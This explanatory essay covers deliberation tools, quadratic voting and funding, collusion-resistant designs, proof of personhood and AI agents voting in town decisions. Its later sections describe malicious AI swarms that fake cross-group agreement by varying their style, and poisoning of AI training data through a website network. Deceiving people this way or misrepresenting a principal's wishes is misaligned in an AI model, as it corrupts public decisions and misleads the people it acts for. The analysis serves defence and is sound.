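AI mediators save organisers' time, but participants still have to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The Habermas Machine predicts how people would rank its drafts, but then asks them to vote. If AI representatives vote too, nobody may notice when the predictions are wrong.

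A simulated debate can look convincing without matching what people think. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated debates with a real deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they discuss an issue. It found that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's views and changing positions in response to other participants were separate properties. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites research in which AI agents systematically missed the dynamics of conflict, a serious fault in a tool for divided societies.

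Simulations may be useful for testing the wording of a question or finding arguments the organisers have overlooked. They are a poor substitute for deliberation among the people themselves when the aim is to secure their cooperation. A farmer whose AI representative accepted a limit on water use has not heard the neighbours' reasons or promised them anything, and may feel no obligation to comply.

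### Who owns the tools

Weinberg warns that a few AI companies and civic technology firms control the infrastructure for this kind of deliberation. They can change or withdraw their tools, and public bodies often lack the staff to audit the tools. Bowling Green collected its votes on open-source software but relied on a Google model to interpret them. Google DeepMind produced both the Habermas Machine experiments and the charity study. The charity study was quite critical of AI facilitation, but independent tests would still be valuable.

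Weinberg recommends publicly governed platforms, technical staff in public bodies and an international certification scheme. *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) proposes a civic communication system made of interoperable apps, with people guiding how it uses AI. If communities can move their conversations between apps, they depend less on any one provider, though they gain less independence if all the apps rely on the same few models.

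### Agreeing on words

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not want deliberation structured towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

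That makes the statement more honest but less useful for guiding action. In a hypothetical example from Weinberg, people disagree over whether to prioritise rural clinics or urban hospitals, and an AI summary reports broad support for "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Like the platitudes that score well on Polis, this summary does not help the government decide where to build. The Habermas Machine's participants did not have to pay for or carry out anything they endorsed, so their approval is weak evidence of whether they would comply with a burdensome policy.

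Organisers can make agreement more meaningful by attaching costs to the options and recording what officials do about the result. Bowling Green's plan recommends five-year cycles with milestones after one and three years, which would let residents check whether the riverfront they voted for is being built.

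## Voting and funding rules that count intensity and discount faction

A town with a list of proposals that its opposed groups can accept still has to choose among them and pay for the result. In an ordinary vote, a resident who mildly dislikes a proposal has the same say as one whose livelihood depends on it. Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes at a rising price, and quadratic funding applies similar arithmetic to donations. Both rules work best when people act independently, but friends, allies and conspirators act together. Plurality's newer designs therefore give less weight to support from people who are closely connected.

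### Why the price is a square

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, imagine a community deciding whether to build a park. The park would be worth $100 each to 10,000 people, while 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. Under majority rule the opponents win, although the park would bring its supporters $978,000 more than it would cost its opponents.

Under quadratic voting, *v* votes cost *v*² dollars:

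| Votes | Total cost | Price of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $4 | $3 |
| 3 | $9 | $5 |
| 4 | $16 | $7 |
| 8 | $64 | $15 |

One more vote costs roughly twice the number of votes a person has already bought. A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth. Suppose everyone thinks one extra vote has a probability *p* of changing the outcome. That vote is worth *pV* to someone who would gain *V* dollars, so she stops at the number of votes *v* where 2*v* = *pV*, or *v* = *pV*/2. Someone who cares twice as much therefore casts twice as many votes.

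If people can buy fractions of a vote, each supporter of the park casts 50*p* votes and each opponent casts *p*. The totals are 500,000*p* and 11,000*p*, so the park wins by about 45 to 1 whatever the value of *p*.

Other pricing rules would distort the result. At a flat $1 per vote, people buy votes only if *pV* is more than $1. In another of Posner and Weyl's examples, one person would gain $1,000 from a project and others would lose $50 each. If a vote has a 1% chance of mattering, it is worth $10 to the first person and 50 cents to each of the others, so the others buy nothing, even if their combined losses would be far more than $1,000. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared four times as much would cast only twice as many votes.

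Posner and Weyl claim that quadratic voting comes close to maximising a group's total welfare, measured by willingness to pay, if voters act independently and have similar beliefs about the chance that a vote will matter. Similar beliefs are more realistic in a large group than in a small one, where someone with extreme views may know better than the rest how close the result will be. Simulations suggest that a few dozen voters are usually enough. But in a very large electorate, the chance that a vote will matter is so small that a purely self-interested voter would spend almost nothing. People who vote out of duty or anger may not follow the formula.

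Organisers can also give everyone an equal budget of credits instead of asking for money. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four issues. Her choices show how much she cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot, but not whether she cares more than her neighbour does.

### Funding public goods

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, apply the same idea to donations. If a project receives gifts of *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, its total funding is:

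(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

One hundred gifts of $1 yield $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from a matching fund supplied by a government or philanthropist. One gift of $100 yields $100, with no match.

Quadratic funding is meant to overcome free riding on public goods. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a flood-warning system would be worth two cents to each of a town's 100 residents. The dollar would bring the town $2 of benefits, but no selfish resident would give up a dollar to get two cents. Under quadratic funding, if everyone has given $1 and one resident adds another cent, total funding rises by about $1, which is worth two cents to her. Residents gain by giving more until an extra dollar of funding is worth only one cent to each of them, or $1 to the whole town. Spending beyond that point would cost more than it is worth.

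Buterin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for selfish, independent donors whose benefits from extra spending gradually diminish. The proof initially ignores the cost of the matching fund. If donors consider the taxes that pay for it, the rule can provide too little funding. Real matching funds are also limited, so organisers have to scale down the subsidies.

### How friends and conspirators break the rules

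Under quadratic voting, one person must spend 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people can cast one vote each for 10 credits in total. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the method's most concerning disadvantage, with or without fixed budgets.

Voters with different goals can also trade support. Suppose one person cares only about a clinic and another only about a library, and each has 100 credits. Acting alone, each casts ten votes for their own project. If both split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that two such colluders each multiply their voting power by √2. By the same arithmetic, 100 colluders, each with a different favourite project, would multiply theirs by ten.

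Collusion does even more damage to quadratic funding. If two people each give $1,000 to a fake project they secretly own, it receives $4,000 and they double their money. Gifts of $1 million each would yield $4 million. Buterin points out in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* that when the matching fund is fixed, two colluders who give enough can take almost all of it.

Colluders have a reason to cheat each other. Suppose two people each have a project and $100 to spend. If each splits the money equally between the projects, each project receives $200. But if one breaks the deal and puts all $100 into her own project, it receives about $291, and her partner's receives $50. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) identifies this as a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to cheat may stop strangers from colluding, but not friends who trust each other or partners who expect to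 meet again in the next funding round.

Quadratic funding can also fail when everyone is honest. Miller, Weyl and Kanich prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) that it overspends if donors care about other people's benefits as well as their own. In their example, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that one person has many friends who donate for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project takes a larger share of a fixed matching fund, even though it helps fewer people.

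Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had already noticed that quadratic funding is supposed to help communities form but relies on its users not having strong ties to begin with.

### Discounting connected support

Plurality breaks with *Radical Markets*, in which Weyl promoted quadratic voting in 2018, mainly over this problem. The newer designs keep the square roots but also account for the ties between people. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) presents this as a way to make the rule resist collusion.

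Buterin's version, pairwise-bounded quadratic funding, starts from the fact that the ordinary subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. If two people give *a* and *b* to the same project, their pair adds 2√(*ab*) to its subsidy. Buterin multiplies this amount by

*M* / (*M* + *T*)

where *T* measures how much the pair's donations overlap. To find it, take each project that both people support, calculate √(*ab*) for their gifts to it, and add up the results. The organisers choose *M*, and a higher value makes the subsidies more generous. The more two people give to the same projects, the smaller the fraction becomes, and no pair can ever draw more than 2*M* in total.

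Connection-oriented quadratic funding, designed by Miller, Weyl and Kanich, sorts donors into groups. For each pair of groups, it separately totals the gifts from people who belong only to the first and the gifts from people who belong only to the second. It then multiplies the two totals, takes the square root and doubles the result to get the pair's contribution. If a donor belongs to several groups, it counts a share of her gift in each.

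Suppose three allies each give $10 to a library and $10 to each of three other projects. Three strangers each give $10 to a clinic but support no other project in common. Let *M* be 10. For the connection-oriented rule, the allies form one group and each stranger forms a separate group.

| | Gifts | Ordinary quadratic subsidy | Pairwise-bounded subsidy | Connection-oriented subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
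| Allies' library | $30 | $60 | $12 | $0 |
| Strangers' clinic | $30 | $60 | $30 | $60 |

Under the pairwise rule, each pair of allies has an overlap of 40, so the fraction is 10/50, while each pair of strangers has an overlap of 10, which makes it 10/20. The connection-oriented rule gives the library no subsidy because all its donors belong to the same group. If one stranger also gave it $10, the subsidy would rise to about $35. The allies therefore have a strong reason to look for support outside their circle.

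Buterin's *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* applies the pairwise method to voting. Each pair of voters has one vote, which the rule divides among the issues they agree on. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything and vote yes on issue C, while David and Eve agree only on C and vote no. The three yes pairs together contribute 11/12 of a vote, but David and Eve contribute a whole vote, so C fails despite majority support.

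If designers judged people's ties by their social media posts, people would soon post in ways that made them look independent. Buterin avoids this by judging ties only by votes or donations. But a commenter on his funding proposal suggested that two conspirators could get around this by never donating to the same project. Each would campaign to persuade unsuspecting people to support a different fake project.

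### The parallel with degressive proportionality

Under degressive proportionality, a larger group gets more votes than a smaller one, but fewer per member. *Plurality*'s *⿻ Voting* (⿻ is the book's symbol for Plurality) traces the reasoning to the statistician Lionel Penrose. If 10,000 people vote independently, as if by tossing coins, most of their votes cancel out and the typical margin is about 100. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together can therefore have as much influence as those 10,000. Penrose proposed that a bloc's voting weight should grow with the square root of its size, so a country with nine times the population of another would get three times the votes. Parts of the European Union's system approximate this.

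Quadratic voting applies the same square-root rule to individuals, so a person's votes on an issue equal the square root of the credits they spend on it. One person who spends 100 credits gets ten votes, while 100 people who spend one credit each get 100 votes in total. Connection-based rules treat a group of allies as something between one person and many independent people.

*Plurality* acknowledges that the square-root rule is ideal only if blocs are perfectly united internally and independent of one another. Real blocs are neither, so the right discount depends on how strong their ties are. Buterin regards the ideal formula as an open research problem. In his own version, the amount colluders can extract grows with the square of the number of accounts they control, and he would prefer it to grow linearly.

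### How the rules have performed

Colorado's legislature has frequently used quadratic voting to prioritise spending, according to *Plurality*, and Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for ideas to improve public services, has used it to help choose projects. Repeated use suggests that people find the rule workable. To show that it improved the choices, organisers would need to compare them with the results of an ordinary vote by the same people. Miller and colleagues cite more direct evidence from survey studies, in which methods resembling quadratic voting gave a more accurate picture of people's preferences.

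Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has the most detailed record. In each round, organisers vet projects, invite donations for a set period and divide a matching fund, usually $50,000 to $200,000. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed these rounds. Six said that ordinary quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and many called it a "popularity contest". Donors had little time to read every proposal, so well-known projects had an advantage.

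Gitcoin introduced the connection-oriented rule in late 2023 and distributed about $4.5 million over the next 38 rounds. Managers chose the new rule, or a blend of it and the old one, in 32 of those rounds, which gave out about $4 million. The paper reports an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of the money, but the share of rounds was 84%.

All eight volunteers thought the new rule distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy. Part of the old rule's appeal was that a dollar might bring a project $100.

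Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 people in five groups. The new rule produced more total welfare than ordinary quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of mutual concern they tested, even when the groups poorly matched people's real ties. But the simulations had a single project and unlimited matching money, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a fixed sum. The researchers were also evaluating their own design, and they did not measure whether the projects that gained money did more good. The results support further trials more strongly than using the rule to allocate a public budget.

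A more recent trial combines individual and group judgements without square roots. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), participants defined eight areas of public benefit, weighted them online, discussed the projects in two rounds of group meetings and then voted individually. Individuals and groups had virtual budgets, and a project won funding only if its supporters' combined budgets could cover its cost. This gives groups an explicit role instead of inferring groups from people's donations.

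### Complexity and unequal budgets

Posner and Weyl say that most earlier schemes for expressing strong preferences were never used because they were too complicated or too easy to manipulate. Critics can make both complaints about quadratic rules. Ordinary quadratic voting is fairly easy to use when software displays the price of each extra vote. Connection-based discounts are harder to explain because the value of a person's support depends on what other people do. The *Komitee Equal Shares* method gives each funded project a "voting receipt" showing how much support came from individuals and how much from groups. Receipts would help people check a decision, but three voters who lose to two may still reject the principle behind the result.

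When votes cost money, richer people can buy more of them. Posner and Weyl reply that this would not let the rich vote themselves the money of the poor. Suppose a proposal in a town of 100 people took $1 from each person in the poorer half and gave $50 to the richest person. That person would pay at most $49, enough for seven votes. The 50 poorer residents could cast a total of 25 votes by spending 25 cents each.

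When people buy votes with money, quadratic voting favors the rich on decisions such as where to put a road, because money matters less to them and they are willing to pay more. Posner and Weyl concede that it would not have protected same-sex couples from Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, if gay and lesbian voters had been too few or too poor. Giving all voters equal credits to spend instead of money would remove the advantage of wealth. Quadratic funding only reduces it, since a $100 gift counts ten times as much as a $1 gift instead of 100 times.

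### Privacy and the right to organise

*Plurality* says that taking account of social ties in a vote requires identity systems that can record them. Such records would carry the same risk of political repression as the records behind a bridging news feed. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it used a less intrusive method and treated everyone who gave to the same project as a group. Pairwise voting likewise needs no data beyond the votes, but it has to link each person's votes across several issues. This threatens the secret ballot unless the system can do the calculation without revealing how anyone voted.

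Grouping people by their choices also penalises those who reach the same conclusion independently. One of the Gitcoin volunteers said this had happened to donors who had watched projects over several rounds and come to trust the same ones. In a vote about how to handle a danger, specialists who agree because they have all examined good evidence could look like a faction.

The discount can also penalise legitimate organising. In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, a commenter asked about people who do not know each other but always support climate projects. Buterin replied that the formula resets each period, so their penalty would not build up. He conceded that the rule discriminates against strong preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does, but argued that close-knit groups need less subsidy because they can already cooperate through social pressure or, for local and national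 groups, taxes. Climate projects might even gain, since they attract people from very different backgrounds.

This reply is convincing for a wealthy club, but less so for people who have struggled to organise at all. It also exposes a conflict between counting intensity and discounting faction. In Posner and Weyl's rough illustration of Proposition 8, most votes cancel out, leaving 8% of voters who would each pay $6,000 for the ban and 4% who would each pay $20,000 to stop it. With a one-in-a-thousand chance that a vote matters, each supporter buys three votes and each opponent buys ten. Out of every 100 voters, the ban gets 24 votes and its opponents get 40. If a discount for voting alike halved the opponents' weight, the ban would win by 24 to 20. But its supporters could face a discount too if they had ties through their churches, so the result would depend on which ties the system detected.

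Acemoglu argues that people keep their liberty by mobilising to defend it. A rule that makes organised support count for less could weaken the groups that hold a government to account. Such discounts are safer for sharing out a grant fund than for deciding on people's basic rights.

### Which coordination problems the rules address

These rules bear mainly on agreement, one of the four tests of coordination capacity. They help a society choose between responses to a danger while taking account of people who would bear unusually heavy burdens. Quadratic funding can also support detection indirectly, for example by paying for disease monitoring that everyone wants but nobody wants to fund alone.

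These rules do much less to secure compliance. In the original version of quadratic voting, the organisers return the money they collect in equal shares, which partly compensates the losers. But in one of Posner and Weyl's examples, a man who suffers an $800 loss gets back only $12 more than he spent on votes. He has little reason to cooperate with the result unless he already thinks the procedure is fair. A matching fund could help pay for a vaccine or for better locks at a laboratory, but it cannot make a careless laboratory use the locks.

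A community can hold a funding round quickly if it already has a list of eligible voters and a matching fund, but in an emergency it may have neither. Somebody also has to supply the money and decide which projects qualify, and the formula does not control those choices. *Plurality* says voting systems are unlikely to have global legitimacy any time soon, which limits their use against dangers that cross borders.

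## Proof of personhood when AI agents take part in decisions

Plurality's tools for ranking, voting and funding rely on the organisers knowing how many people are taking part. In a Sybil attack, one actor gains undue influence by posing as many separate participants. The proposed defence is proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. AI agents complicate this defence because some pose as people, while others act for real people who want their help.

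### What a false account is worth

Suppose every account in a quadratic vote gets 100 credits, enough to cast ten votes on a single issue. Someone with 100 false accounts can then add 1,000 votes. An honest voter would need a million credits to cast that many from one account.

In quadratic funding, a gift of *B* dollars split equally among *k* false donors produces *kB* dollars. Someone who splits $100 among 100 false donors can therefore obtain $10,000 for their own project, though a real fund might run out before paying that much. With the full $10,000, they would profit even if each false account cost $98 to set up.

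False accounts can also distort bridging scores. In the town that debated its main street, the proposal to ban cars permanently scored only 0.16 because one of the ten shopkeepers supported it. If thirty false accounts copied the shopkeepers' votes on every other statement, the software would place them in the shopkeepers' group. They could then support the ban and raise its score to about 0.71.

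Such attacks predate modern AI. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). AI now makes fake participants cheaper to create and more convincing. It can solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out and generate a selfie of a nonexistent person holding a matching driving licence. Charging for accounts deters some attackers, but also deters poor people and does little to stop highly profitable attacks.

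### Four properties that organisers confuse

A check may establish that whoever controls an account is human, has no other account, is a particular named person, or is free to act as they choose. Establishing one of these may not establish the others.

A landlord who votes through two accounts would pass a check that he is human but should fail a check that he is unique. A passport check would also reveal his name, which the organisers don't need in order to count his vote only once. His tenant may pass all three checks and still not be voting freely, if she votes as he tells her because she fears eviction. Polling stations protect her with a booth and a secret ballot, but voting by phone at home offers no such protection, however well the system has checked her identity.

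### How the main methods work

Governments already keep lists of their citizens, and zero-knowledge proofs could let people use those lists without revealing their names. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. In one common design, an official checks a woman's documents and puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When she registers for a vote, the phone combines a secret number in the credential with the name of the vote to produce a pseudonym. It also proves that the pseudonym came from a genuine credential, without revealing which credential. If she registers again, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the system rejects it. In another vote she gets a different pseudonym, so nobody can connect the two pseudonyms.

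World ID, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman and formerly called Worldcoin, verifies people by their irises rather than through the state. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's eyes, and software turns the iris pattern into a code. If the code matches none of the earlier ones, the person receives a credential. Irises suit this purpose because they are highly distinctive and stay the same for years, but that stability also means a person cannot replace a stolen iris code as they would a password.

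Vouching uses people's knowledge of one another. In Proof of Humanity, applicants submit a video and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. For several days, any member can challenge the application. If an online court finds that the applicant broke the rules, the challenger gets the deposit. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, review methods of this kind, which depend on human judgement. They argue that most digital identity systems merely rely on trusted authorities, without settling who checks those authorities.

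Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, had all its members log on at the same moment every one to three weeks and gave them two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each puzzle, they picked the sequence of pictures that told a story. Because it is hard to take two tests at once, most people could keep only one account.

| Method | Human? | Unique? | Who learns the name? | Acting freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
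| State identity with zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, if officials check properly | Within one country | The state, when it issues the credential | Not checked |
| Iris scan | Yes, unless someone fools the Orb | Among people already scanned | Nobody needs to | Not checked |
| Vouching | If the vouchers are honest | Only if members spot duplicates | Often the vouchers | Not checked |
| Timed puzzles | Only while AI cannot solve them | Mostly, though a few people managed two or three accounts | Nobody needs to | Not checked |

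Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, define a personhood credential by two requirements and leave the choice between these methods open. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and people can use it under pseudonyms that the issuer and the services cannot trace, even by working together. Issuers should also require regular renewal, which limits theft and resale. The credentials' security relies on the fact that AI cannot yet pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography.

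They want several competing issuers, so that no single one can decide who counts as a person. This suits a social network trying to stop someone from opening thousands of accounts, but it creates a problem for voting. If a vote accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can register with each and cast 50 quadratic votes instead of 10. The organisers would have to accept a single issuer or find a way to detect duplicates across issuers without exposing anyone's identity.

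Cryptographers have begun to study such systems more formally. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a participant should be reputable as well as real and unique.

### How people on Idena rented out their identities

Idena is the best-documented test of a system that checks that its participants are people and pays them to take part. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch until a crisis in May 2022. Its puzzles stopped bots from creating false accounts during this period. The network also made accounts hard to sell by locking up a fifth of their earnings. A seller could withdraw this money right after the sale, which would cancel the account, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

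Operators instead paid people to solve the puzzles, kept the secret keys that controlled the accounts and collected the rewards. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per round for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards. Two of the largest operators, in Russia and Indonesia, confirmed that they paid participants, and photographs showed that some participants were children.

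Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. They distinguish keeping bots out from preventing people from being controlled like bots, and Idena failed at the second. They infer from transaction patterns that operators held other people's keys. They also infer that participants did not understand the arrangement, partly because nobody complained or went to court, but some may have made an informed choice. Two of the three researchers held Idena tokens and one had founded the network, but these interests gave them little reason to exaggerate its failure.

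In 2021, Idena began discounting connected accounts by giving each declared pool of accounts a single vote, which limited the political damage. In May 2022, people outside the pools held only 27% of accounts but about 89% of the voting power, which they used to change the protocol. The rule worked because operators had declared their pools to save on running costs. An operator who cared more about votes than money could have kept the accounts separate.

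In 2023, sellers on Chinese websites offered World ID credentials from people in countries including Cambodia and Kenya, reportedly for as little as $30 at one point. At that price, the man with 100 false donors would spend $3,000 on accounts and $100 on gifts to obtain $10,000.

### Regulators, exclusion and the power of issuers

Paying people to enrol has also caused legal trouble for World. Kenya's data protection authority found that offering tokens for scans broke the rule that people must give their data voluntarily, and that the company had not assessed the risks beforehand. Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* reports that the company has since deleted its Kenyan biometric data.

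Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop scanning irises in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned minors, given people too little information and refused to let them withdraw consent. About 400,000 people in Spain had had their irises scanned by then, in exchange for tokens worth around €80, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026). In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator, which leads the case in Europe, ordered World to delete iris codes it had collected without adequate security.

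World appealed, and its chief privacy officer said the ruling concerned a process the company had abandoned. He told Biometric Update that the company now encrypts each code, splits it into three pieces and stores them in databases owned by third parties, including universities. The company reopened in Barcelona on 12 February 2026 but suspended its relaunch four days later after another warning, as El Periódico reported in *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026).

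The Bavarian order also requires World to let people erase their data, which is hard to reconcile with uniqueness. Once the system has deleted a person's iris data, it cannot recognise them on a second visit. Cancelling the old credential when the data is erased would prevent anyone from holding two at once, but someone banned from a service could erase their data and return as a new user.

Disputes between digital ID issuers and regulators can hurt users. Yoti, a digital identity company, planned to halt its app in Spain on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would no longer get updates (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). A city that had tied its voting system to the app would have had to find another supplier or leave some voters with outdated software.

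Some people would never get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Others may also dismiss what people without credentials say as the work of a bot.

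An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist and use them itself. Strong privacy makes this harder to detect, because outsiders cannot trace a suspicious vote back to the credential behind it. Auditors can compare the number of credentials with the population, but a government could still add a few thousand invented citizens in a country of millions without being noticed. For this reason, Adler and colleagues want outside audits and published code.

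### Identity built from relationships

In Weyl's own proposal, *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022), an account holds tokens that its owner cannot transfer. Each token records a tie to an organisation, such as a degree, a job or membership of a church, and that organisation issues it. The proposal does not require a list of everyone, and nobody tries to ensure that each person has only one account.

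The proposal offers four defences against Sybil attacks:

- A community can refuse votes to accounts whose tokens look like those of a bot.
- It can give more weight to accounts with reputable tokens, such as professional licences.
- It can accept a specialised token that certifies personhood.
- It can give less weight to voters who share many of the same ties.

The last defence uses the discount for connected support to resist Sybil attacks. It gives the same discount to 1,000 accounts tied only to one new club, whether they belong to bots or to loyal members. To pass as 1,000 independent people, an attacker would have to place false accounts in many unrelated communities. This defence applies Simmel's theory of identity.

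These ties also protect an account from theft. A woman who loses her secret key can recover it if people from enough of her communities confirm who she is. A buyer would therefore hesitate to pay for her account, since she could reclaim it through her church and employer. But the possibility of recovery deters sales more than rentals. On Idena, operators and participants had a continuing arrangement, and a participant who is content with the money has no reason to reclaim the account.

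Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest conference could sell proof of attendance, and that people could hide their ties to avoid the discount. They suggest beginning with churches, workplaces and schools, whose members know one another offline. They also warn that someone could use the same records to discriminate against a group or choose targets for attack, and propose zero-knowledge proofs as a partial safeguard. Under this plural form of identity, people with few ties, such as new immigrants or those who have just left a religious sect, may look more like bots than well-connected fraudsters do, and could lose part of their vote.

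### Whom an agent represents

An AI agent may act for one verified person, called its principal. For example, Ana's agent might read the council's papers, tell her what matters and vote as she instructs. A property developer might run 2,000 agents that each pose as a different resident and promote his plans. Other agents have no identifiable principal, or claim to represent a user who does not exist.

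Adler and colleagues suggest using personhood credentials to tell these cases apart. Ana's agent could prove that it acts for a credential holder without giving her name. If it broke the rules and she did nothing, the service could suspend her ability to authorise agents. A service could also see that the developer's 2,000 agents share one principal, without learning who he is. Adler and colleagues recognise that somebody harmed by an agent may need the principal's name to sue, which a personhood credential does not supply.

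Standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. Vouched, a Seattle company, has donated a framework called Model Context Protocol – Identity to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect AI models to outside software. A shared standard would help services read one another's credentials, but a voting system would still need rules on what agents may do.

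Some agents represent a community. On the website Civic AI, Tang and the researcher Caroline Green propose local AI stewards called Kami, which a neighbourhood, school or union would govern and could shut down. A Kami could contribute to a debate, but giving it a vote would count its community's members twice.

### A vote with 1,000 people and 50,000 agents

Imagine a town of 1,000 people voting on a flood barrier, with 550 in favour and 450 against. Six hundred residents have one agent each, and 330 of them support the barrier. Ten opponents run 2,000 agents each. The other 29,400 agents have no known principal, and all of them oppose the barrier. The town could count the votes in several ways:

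| Rule | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Every person and every agent has a vote | 880 | 50,120 |
| Every person has a vote, and so does every agent with a known principal | 880 | 20,720 |
| Each person has one vote, which an agent may cast for them | 550 | 450 |
| Agents vote in a separate chamber | 330 | 49,670 |

Agent identifiers exclude the 29,400 agents with no known principal, but the barrier still loses the vote because ten people control 20,000 of the agents that remain. Identifiers therefore need to be combined with a limit on the number of agents per person. Identifiers may be more useful in the debate before the vote, where the town could let each resident send one agent and label what it writes.

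A separate chamber for agents is dangerous if it has a veto, since whoever runs the most agents will control it. The town could instead give the chamber one seat for each person with an agent. The barrier would then win there 330 to 280, but the 390 residents without agents would have no say in that vote. It would be safer to let the agents advise and leave the decision to the people.

One vote per person gives the right result here no matter how many agents anyone runs. Residents could still delegate to an agent if they could easily take the power back. For example, the town could show Ana how her agent has voted and give her a day to change the vote before the count. If she could change it in secret, someone who paid for her vote could never be sure how it was finally cast. This protection fails if the buyer controls her account, as operators did on Idena.

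The rule also makes people's credentials more valuable to an attacker. The owners of the large fleets gain nothing from 20,000 agents, but if they rented the credentials of 51 of the barrier's supporters, the barrier would lose by 501 to 499. This would cost $714 at $14 each, the most that an Idena account typically earned in a round. A system that stops bots can therefore still be cheap to corrupt, although real residents might demand more or report the offer to the police.

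### Swarms that fake agreement

AI agents can influence a vote without voting themselves. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), including Tang and Bostrom, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

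Older bots repeated the same messages, so investigators could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm of AI agents could give each account its own slang and posting times. It could also enter communities that usually disagree and argue for the same claim in the terms each finds persuasive, creating the appearance of the cross-group agreement that bridging tools are meant to detect.

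Evidence for large effects is still limited. In Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign relied on human labour, but language models have since changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments. Schroeder and colleagues present most of the harms as conditional. A follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), covers the risks to democracy and development in Africa.

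Schroeder and colleagues say stronger evidence of where posts come from is one of the most promising defences, but they call proof of humanity "no panacea". Attackers can hijack verified accounts, and real-name rules endanger dissidents. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, with periodic checks. They also want platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated behaviour, with public audits. Such monitoring could misclassify a genuine protest movement as an AI swarm, because these movements can also grow suddenly and repeat the same demands. A government could exploit that confusion to silence its opponents.

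### Real voters who make the same mistake

Proof of personhood can show that each vote comes from a different person, but it does not make people's judgements independent. If a swarm of AI agents misleads half a town about the cost of a flood barrier, the result may rest on a falsehood even if every vote is genuine. A swarm can also make people think that many others already share a view, which weakens the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires.

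Agents built on the same model create a similar problem. Suppose the 600 residents with agents let them vote, and the agents misread their owners' wishes one time in six. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to be misread, 55 supporters and 45 opponents have their votes switched on average, and the barrier still wins by 540 to 460. But if a flaw in the shared model switches only the 55 supporters' votes, the barrier loses by 505 to 495, even though every agent still has a verified principal.

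An attacker could try to create such a flaw. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network of websites, known as Pravda, that repeats articles across hundreds of domains and attracts few human readers. They think it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training AI. If false claims enter a widely used model this way, they could reach thousands of personal agents at once. To guard against this, residents could use agents built on different models, and the town could check a random sample of delegated votes with the people who delegated them.

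### A global registry

A single worldwide register would prevent people from enrolling with several issuers, but it would also concentrate power. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that such a register becomes harder to refuse as it grows. If it distributed money or votes, even people who distrusted it would have to join to avoid losing out. It could therefore keep growing even after operators had captured many of its accounts.

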